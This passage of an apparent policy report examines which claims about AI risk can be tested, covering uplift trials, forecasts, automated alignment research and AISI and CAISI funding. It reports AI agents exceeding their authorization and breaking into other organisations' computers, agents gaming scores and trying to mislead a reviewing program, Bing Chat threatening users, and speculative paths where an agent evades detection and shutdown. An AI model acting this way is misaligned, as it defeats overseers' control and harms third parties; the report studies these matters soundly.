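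It should then run the trial anyway. Drugs expire, and a government that bought Tamiflu in 2006 had to decide within five to seven years whether to buy it again. If there is a 60% chance that the drug doesn't work, the trial would save an average of $60 million on the next order alone, three times the trial's cost. The same reasoning applies to a foundation, whose grants usually come up for renewal every few years.

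Some steps can never be tested this way. A trial in ordinary flu can't show how well a drug will work against a virus that doesn't exist yet, and no experiment can show whether two governments will answer the phone in a nuclear crisis. Funders can rely only on judgement for those steps, which is a good reason to test the others.

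## Which claims about AI risk can be tested

The case for a grant to make AI safer also has steps that researchers can test and steps that they can't. It depends on four claims:

- the hazard exists, meaning that AI systems have some dangerous ability or tendency;
- the hazard could become catastrophic;
- some remedy reduces it;
- the grant makes developers or governments more likely to use the remedy.

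A funder can guess a number for each claim and multiply the numbers. Suppose a hazard is 80% likely to exist and, if it does, has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A remedy would remove a tenth of that chance, and a $10 million grant would make the remedy one percentage point more likely to be used. The grant then cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 8 in a million. That is 20 times the 0.4 in a million an impartial donor would require, using the earlier figures of $5,000 a life and 5 billion deaths.

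If an experiment showed that the remedy removes 0.5% of the danger instead of 10%, the grant would only just break even. The grant would not break even if the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 1%, but no experiment can check that chance directly.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard exists | Trials with people, experiments on AI models, records of incidents | How common it is outside the test |
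| It could become catastrophic | Forecasts, theoretical models, tests of single steps towards a disaster | Whether all the steps would happen together |
| A remedy reduces it | Tests of the same model with and without the remedy | Whether it works on dangers nobody has measured |
| The grant makes the remedy more likely to be used | Records of what developers adopt, comparisons with similar projects that got no money | Who else would have paid |

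### Why nobody can run a trial of the final outcome

Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. A trial would need many independent worlds, some with the programme and some without it. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of worlds in each group is then

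n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the programme and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With risks of 1% and 0.5%, each group needs about 4,700 worlds. About 47 worlds would suffer a catastrophe without the programme, compared with about 23 with it.

Detecting smaller effects would require far more worlds. The donor in the earlier example would fund a $10 billion AI programme if it cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points. To detect that cut, from 1% to 0.96%, researchers would need about 950,000 worlds in each group.

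Waiting doesn't help much either. If the risk is 1% per decade, observing 4,700 decades would take 47,000 years, and the study could not continue after an extinction. Someone who initially thinks the programme is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be only 50.1% confident that it halves the risk after one decade without an extinction.

Researchers can study smaller, more common failures instead. About 200 cases in each group are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. The funder then has to assume that whatever prevents the small failures also prevents the catastrophic ones. British officials made a similar assumption about Tamiflu when they inferred that it would reduce deaths because it made illness milder.

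### Novices in a laboratory

A common fear is that *language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim in a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

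Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut novices' chances of success by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

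Other results were more favourable to AI. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the stage was higher in the AI group. In an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is fair to conclude that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices five times as successful in the laboratory, but not that they made no difference.

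Tests of planning and analysis show much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

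The gap may be partly due to participants' lack of practice at laboratory work, which no chatbot can supply, but the models' advice was also poor. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what they and a colleague had found when they read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants could do the planning step entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as getting the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong ones and used them. Only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

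Those 29 people may have been more careful than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Still, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, which is a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial.

Nobody seems to have published a finished laboratory trial of 2026 models. The closest successor is a study of computer hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills, but most estimates for completing whole attacks were too uncertain to rule out chance.

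Most other trials are tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight participants and a pilot by another group with ten. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The study included no laboratory work, and the difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the study can't support any conclusion because its sample was small and included a large outlier.

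### What the incidents of 2026 establish

Incident reports can show whether AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, ever exceed their instructions, so this question doesn't need a trial. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases of agents acting outside their authorization, including some where agents broke into other organisations' computers during security tests.

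One well-documented case is enough to show that this hazard exists. Investigators don't need a control group to show this, just as NASA didn't need one for its deflection test. The incidents don't show how common the behaviour is, because that would also require counting the times agents did similar work and stayed within bounds.

We can learn almost nothing from these incidents about the chance of a catastrophe. An agent might have to avoid detection for much longer to cause one, keep control of computers while people tried to shut it down, and be able to do physical or economic damage on an enormous scale. Breaking into a computer is one step towards that. People discovered these incidents and responded, which may be reassuring, but there may be others that nobody discovered.

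The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak reassurance. Suppose investigators had documented 20 independent incidents and none had become a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of the next one becoming a catastrophe could still be as high as 14%. It could also be one in a million. The next incident may also involve a more capable agent or better defences, so the first 20 might be a poor guide to it.

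### What forecasts add

Funders often ask experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe because there is so little evidence about it. The biology trial was a rare opportunity to test how well such people answer a related question. Before they knew the results, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast how many novices would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with the outcome.

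| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, did worst. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance, but every group expected AI to help more than it appeared to.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined "major" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasters who disagree that much could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same grant is worth making.

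Forecasts are most useful for estimating what a test result implies about the risk of a catastrophe that can't be tested directly. Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk of a major outbreak if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. A funder could use that estimate to decide, before a new trial, which results would justify paying for more protection.

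A forecast is still only a judgement, and people can't learn from their mistakes about events that have never happened. If 2028 passes without a major outbreak, the forecaster who said 0.005% and the one who said 1% will both look right. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts, the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They may have learned something or been reluctant to stand out.

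Surveys about AI risk in general have the same weakness. In the survey that Jones used, a change of wording doubled AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk, which also doubles the estimated value of any remedy that removes a fixed share of that risk. AI researchers understand the technology, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to calibrate their answers against. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to respond. Surveys are therefore good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence that it is 5% rather than 0.5%.

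### Testing a remedy

Researchers can experiment on AI models much more easily than on worlds, because they can copy the models. They can train one copy and leave another alone, knowing that the two started out identical, so they don't need random assignment to make the comparison fair.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used this advantage in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to test whether AI agents could find ways to make other AI models behave better. An *alignment failure* is behaviour that goes against what people want from a model. Their August 2026 study covered ten such failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes to flatter them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

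For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received the model's score on several *benchmarks*, or standard tests, and then tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers. A separate program rejected any method that significantly worsened the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

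To check whether the winning methods worked only on those benchmarks, Chen and colleagues tested them on another benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The selected methods also did better in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

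This is good evidence that the remedies reduce the failures they were designed for. The comparison with human researchers is weaker. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and selecting the best result inflates it (the optimizer's curse), which explains some of their lead. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

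The researchers also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the simulated conversations. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic, which sells these models, or on its fellowship programme, but the team published its code and benchmarks so that outsiders can repeat the work.

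The more serious limitation is that the study included only failures that somebody had already described and learned to measure. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. A catastrophic failure might have no benchmark, or appear only after days of work in the real world. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

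*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how using AI to do safety research could go wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work needed to make advanced AI safe is hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor people notice, leading developers to release a dangerous system they believed was safe. Success on tasks with clear scores is little evidence that automated researchers would avoid such errors in work that is harder to check.

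Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Incident reports can't supply a rate like this. However, the rate covers only the cheating that the monitor caught in one set of tasks.

There is less evidence about safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. In the hacking trial, half the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts. Aguirre and colleagues thought the refusals made participants less efficient, but they hadn't randomly assigned anyone to a model with or without safeguards. A repeat of the biology trial could randomly assign a third group to models with their classifiers switched on.

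### Whether the grant changes anything

A remedy that works can still be a poor use of money if developers would ignore it or someone else would pay for it anyway. Jones had to assume his effectiveness figure, which combines these two possibilities with how well the remedy works.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published an account of the biology trial by someone who helped run it (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, not money, and suggests that AI companies could pool funds for trials. If that is right, another $2 million from a philanthropist might only save the companies $2 million, while a grant to train people to run trials might achieve more.

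Funders could test some of these claims themselves. A foundation with 40 proposals of similar quality and money for 20 could choose by lottery, then count the methods from each group that developers had adopted three years later. Twenty proposals in each group would be enough to detect a rise in adoption from 10% to 50%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 200 in each group, more than most foundations could find in this field.

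### Trials of models that no longer matter

According to METR, four leading models came out while the biology trial was running. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. The hacking trial ended in January 2026 and RAND published it in May, when developers already had newer models than the ones it tested. AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so trials like these can't inform the original decision to release.

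Some results stay valid longer than others. If a model clearly helps novices, its more capable successors probably will too, unless developers add safeguards, but a finding of no effect goes out of date much faster. The success rate of people without AI, 6.6% in this trial, should change slowly. METR's author considers it one of the trial's most useful results because experts had disagreed so much about it.

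How long a finding holds true also depends on what caused it. In a randomized trial of medical chatbots, people who used one were less likely to identify their condition than people who didn't, although the same chatbots did well when researchers gave them the cases directly. Participants left out details or overlooked the right answer, and a more knowledgeable model wouldn't necessarily fix that. One of the researchers wrote in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. In the biology trial, part of the problem was wrong advice, and newer models have already corrected some of it.

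METR's author proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests of each new model in between. If a trial found that a model was more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the developer could tighten its safeguards. That works only if a few months of extra risk is tolerable and the developer still controls the release. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download and modify can't take the copies back.

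## Whether the trial standard is too strict for AI, or public spending too loose

Britain and the United States each fund a government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, though no trial has shown that such testing prevents disasters.

The British government's Spending Review of June 2025 gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A columnist in Mint puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. The figures are consistent, because the review set budgets three to four years ahead and £240 million would last just over three and a half years at that rate. The Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million in October 2026, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, so the new annual budget is unclear. Healey called national security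 the first duty of any government, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). He also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

The American office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is a maximum, because Congress allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million out of at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*.

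CAISI costs each American about 3 cents a year, while AISI costs each Briton nearly £1. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's total budget is almost nine times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at almost six, which would correspond to a British budget of about £45 million, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Philanthropists were paying for this kind of work years earlier. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago to help reduce the risks of AI, and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India. They gave more than $600 million to all causes in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly on Coefficient Giving's advice, although global health has received the largest share of their giving so far. OpenAI has since become one of the leading AI developers, and it is still hard to say whether the $30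 million made AI safer.

### Who asks for proof

Hardly anyone asks for a randomized trial before paying for AI safety research. People demand evidence mainly when somebody proposes regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

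None of these critics insisted on trials. The biology trial measured marginal risk by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but a good study of how criminals use chatbots can also measure it.

Lofgren seems to want stronger evidence for regulation than for research. In 2026 the House science committee, where she was the senior Democrat, considered a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Lofgren said she would have supported it. She had wanted strong evidence before California imposed duties on AI companies, but would fund tests on much less. Her position is consistent, because a bad rule can cost companies and their customers a great deal, while a useless test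 mostly wastes the tester's budget.

### Can a high bar keep evidence from appearing?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high evidence bar for regulation can defeat its own purpose. A government that waits for evidence gets only what somebody chooses to produce, and much AI research comes from the companies the government might regulate. The paper's example is Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft released in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

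Companies also have a legal reason to write less down. Lawyers advise them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help someone win a lawsuit against them.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to require reports sooner, because the reports will supply some of the missing knowledge.

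They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine in place and five more partly in place. Britain and Canada each had one, a government institute.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and many other scientists prepared for governments, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they understand a risk, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may occur before they act. Process regulation partly resolves this dilemma, because it lets a government start collecting evidence without committing to a ban.

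Some of the examples that Casper and colleagues give are weaker than their argument. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger looked reliable because it had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights were too few to show that it was safe, since at the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of disaster on the next flight could still have been as high as 28%. NASA had also received safety warnings, so the mistake was to count past flights and ignore other evidence. The example supports a broader view of what counts as evidence more than it supports acting without any.

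They also recall how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". But those dangers were real, and to learn how often such demands do harm, one would also have to count the false alarms, where waiting saved money.

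Casper and colleagues dismiss the burden of registering advanced models too quickly. They call some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with all the dangers that AI might pose to society. They should compare it with only the part of those dangers that registration would remove, which might be small. Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to disclose. Independent assessments would help with that if the assessors have enough access.

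### The case for waiting

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Its main condition, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, is that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The group also proposed a catalogue of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a catalogue of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to different conditions. They called for incident reporting and a registry, but didn't say what regulators should do about either.

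Casper and colleagues reply that these goals are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them, and that a catalogue of AI risks already existed. They also found that the article didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta. A later version acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but gave no details. The omission is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

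The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither rejects requiring strong evidence before strict limits on AI. They differ over how much a government should do in the meantime, and Bommasani's group doesn't define a "high" standard. If it means that the catastrophe must already have happened, no rule to prevent the first one could meet it. But a government can say in advance what result would justify strict limits if the standard is something like a large rise in the number of novices who can make a virus.

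The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, object to the probabilities. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they wrote that estimating the risk from *artificial general intelligence* (AI that could do most of what people can) is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. The 200-fold spread in forecasts of a major disease outbreak suggests they have a point.

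But in a 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks, even considering only the well-understood ways AI could do harm. They compare this to pandemic preparation. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think computer security is in a worse state, because experts in the field have no tradition of estimating the risk of a very large attack. They think AI makes such existing dangers worse, and they reject extinction as a basis for policy.

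Britain can defend AISI's budget without settling that disagreement. Suppose the danger is a cyberattack that would do £10 billion of damage. AISI's £66 million a year would be worth paying if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.66 percentage points. Now suppose the danger is a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and the same share of Britons. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, AISI would need to cut the yearly chance by only about one in a million. An official who considers only cyberattacks has to believe that AISI reduces the yearly chance by much more, but can check part of that belief because cyberattacks are common.

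The disagreement matters much more for a measure that only an enormous danger could justify, such as a long halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't settle whether to impose a halt, because a government that allows development to continue is also betting that the risk is too small to justify one, even if nobody writes down a number. Their best answer would be that people can imagine any number of disasters, and a government can't stop a useful technology for each one.

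Two writers in Breakthrough Journal made a related demand in November 2026, that anyone who predicts a technological catastrophe set out the path from today's systems to the disaster. Both have long been sceptical of such predictions. They criticise a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, but thought that AI might secretly manufacture powerful greenhouse gases on a vast scale. The two writers ask why an AI that could do this couldn't also make more warheads. They also argue that extinction is the wrong test, because a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions is reason enough to act.

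Asking for a specific path to disaster makes sense because researchers can test some of its steps. But it can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because analysts may not think of every path. If a path has five steps and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of disaster is about 3%, so any one path sounds far-fetched. If there are ten independent paths like it, the chance of disaster is 27%, but an analyst who has thought of only three will estimate 9%.

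The same writers note that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, often with the usual safeguards switched off. They compare these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison is fair for commercial products, but Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, wasn't part of the test. A rule that applied only once a model was released to the public would not have covered that incident.

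Tuna told Forbes India that early accidents led the US to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that thoughtful rules beforehand could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She overstates the damage to the industry, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. But her argument gives people who dislike regulation a reason to accept some of it early, because voters and legislators who have just lived through a disaster may demand much harsher rules.

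### Is public money too easy to get?

AI safety research doesn't fit the complaint Mueller and Stewart made about homeland security, that governments spent far too much for the risk they removed. CAISI's $10 million is a thirtieth of what Congress spends on asteroid defence. Even the $100 million that Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need would be a third of that amount.

A small budget can also be poorly spent. Transformer's article points out that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. By November CAISI still wasn't publishing them and had no permanent head, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which uses the office's new initials. Officials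 can learn from unpublished tests, but outside researchers can't check them, so anyone who wants better evidence before the government regulates AI should want CAISI to publish.

The number of vulnerabilities an institute finds is only a rough guide to what it achieves, because the developer might have found them anyway. AISI could measure how often this happens with minor flaws by reporting a randomly chosen half at once and the other half two weeks later, then counting how many of the second half the developer had found by itself. If AISI found 40 minor flaws and the developer found 15 of the 20 held back, AISI would have made much less difference than the count of 40 suggests. Delaying reports of serious flaws would be too dangerous, so this method wouldn't work for them.

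Some of the new British money raises a different concern, that the government could come to depend on companies whose models it tests. It is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI tests models from both companies. The credits may be excellent value, but relying on them would give the government another reason to avoid a quarrel with the two companies. Casper and colleagues worry about this kind of entanglement.

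Spending could be too loose in another sense if a government imposes costly rules on weak evidence. Companies and their customers pay most of the cost of a rule, so little of it appears in the public budget. Circular A-4 doesn't bind Congress, which can enact such a rule without showing that its benefits exceed its costs. The argument for funding tests despite weak evidence doesn't automatically justify a rule that costs a thousand times as much.

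### Matching the evidence to the measure

Bommasani's phrase "highly committal" and Casper's distinction between process and substance both suggest a middle position, in which a measure needs more evidence the more it costs and the harder it is to reverse.

By the argument from inductive risk, a measure is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real is at least F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a needless measure and M is the loss from missing a needed one. Suppose a $10 million research grant would avoid $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. The grant is worthwhile if the danger has at least a 1% chance of being real. A year's halt to the development of more advanced AI might cost $200 billion and avoid $1 trillion of harm, so it would need a probability of at least 17%.

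The threshold is higher for the halt than for the grant because the halt avoids less harm per dollar. If the halt avoided $20 trillion of harm, its threshold would fall to 1%, the same as the grant's. So a high cost alone doesn't justify requiring strong evidence. Someone who wants strong evidence before a halt also has to argue that its benefits are modest for its cost, or that it might do harm.

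A halt might well do harm, because it could make a catastrophe more likely if American companies stopped and less careful developers elsewhere didn't. Suppose the danger is known to be real, and a halt would cost the government $200 billion, avoid $1 trillion of harm if it worked and add $1 trillion if it backfired. The expected benefit would exceed the cost only if the halt were more than 60% likely to work. Experiments on AI models can help show that the danger exists, but not how rival countries would respond to a halt. Evidence on that has to come from treaties, inspections and intelligence.

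Being able to repeal a rule limits how much money it can waste. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and, if the danger is real, would avoid $200 billion of harm over ten years, after its own costs. If the government can't repeal the rule for ten years, an unneeded rule wastes $100 billion, so the rule is worth adopting only if the probability that the danger is real is above about 33%. If good tests after one year will show whether the danger is real, and the government will repeal the rule if it isn't, an unneeded rule wastes at most $10 billion and the threshold falls to about 5%.

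Delay can be irreversible too, which those who favour waiting sometimes forget. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, no later rule can recall it. Governments also don't always repeal measures when they could. Eight years after September 11, American governments were still spending an extra $75 billion a year on domestic security, so an official should treat a "temporary" measure as permanent unless the law sets an end date.

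On this view, a research grant usually needs little evidence, because the worst likely outcome is that the money achieves nothing. A grant needs more if it could itself do harm, for example by helping to build a more powerful AI system or by publishing a recipe for a virus. F then includes the possible damage as well as the price, so the $30 million for OpenAI needed much better evidence than $30 million for a survey of laboratory safety would.

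The bar for imposing a reporting duty should also be fairly low, and opponents of a halt have as much reason to support the duty as those who want a halt. Take the halt that avoids $1 trillion of harm, net of its cost, if the danger is real and wastes $200 billion if it isn't. An official who thinks the danger is 20% likely to be real would order the halt, for an expected gain of $40 billion. If developers' reports showed for certain whether the danger was real, the official would halt only when necessary and the expected gain would rise to $200 billion, so the information is worth $160 billion. An official who puts the danger at 10% wouldn't order the halt without the reports, and would gain $100 billion on average from the same information. Actual reports would be far less conclusive, but if they were worth even 1% of that $100 billion, the government could justify a reporting duty that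 cost companies $1 billion.

The duty has to produce information that could change the decision. A rule requiring companies to file long documents nobody reads fails this test, however little it costs. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare different developers' documents, which would give someone a reason to read them.

### Paying in stages and deciding in advance

A funder that can't get strong evidence before it starts paying may be able to get it before committing the full amount. Suppose a $10 million project has a 10% chance of producing something worth $50 million, and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is $5 million, so a funder that pays the full cost upfront loses $5 million on average. Suppose a $1 million pilot would show whether the project will work. The funder then pays the remaining $9 million only in the one case in ten where it does, so the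 expected cost falls to $1.9 million and the project is worth funding.

Staged funding depends on a pilot that can tell useful projects from useless ones. If half of the useless projects look promising in the pilot, the funder will pay for many of them, and the expected cost will rise to nearly $6 million, more than the expected benefit. For the benefit to cover the cost in this example, the pilot has to screen out at least 62% of the useless projects. Researchers also learn what a funder wants to see, so if the pilot counts published papers, they will probably publish more papers even if their work is no more useful.

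Obernolte withdrew his amendment because nobody knew how much CAISI would need, but Congress could fund the office in stages. It could provide $20 million now and allow increases towards $100 million if CAISI hires enough qualified testers, publishes its results and finds flaws that developers then fix. Meeting these conditions would show that the office can do its job, which is sensible to establish before multiplying its budget by ten, though it wouldn't show that CAISI had prevented a catastrophe.

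Stricter rules can depend on test results in a similar way. A government announces in advance that if a particular test gives a particular result, developers must take a particular precaution. Before it does so, it has to decide:

- what result counts, and how certain it must be;
- who runs the test, and how they get access to the model;
- what the developer must do, and by when;
- what happens if the result is unclear or late.

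The advantage is that both sides have to say what would change their minds before they know the result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices completed the laboratory tasks with a model's help and only 5% without it. A sceptic might agree in advance that, given this result, companies should restrict the model's help with biology. The sceptic then can't easily ask for more evidence if a trial finds this, and people who fear the model can't easily ignore a trial that finds no difference.

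An unclear result is the hardest case, and probably the most common one. If a precaution had required a statistically significant result from the biology trial, a real doubling of novices' odds of success would have failed to trigger it about two times in three. A lower threshold for action would miss fewer dangers but cause more false alarms. Statistics alone can't determine how many of each to accept, because that depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

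A bill in Congress shows one way to deal with late results. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine certain powerful models before release, to see whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

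Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, by contrast, companies choose whether to give the government early access, and the order rules out compulsory licences. The bill would give officials evidence that companies can now withhold, and a needless review would cause a delay of only about two months. The deadline favours developers, since a slow or understaffed review has the same result as one that finds no problems. It also leaves too little time for most trials with people, because the biology trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The NSA would have to rely on quick tests and on trials of earlier models.

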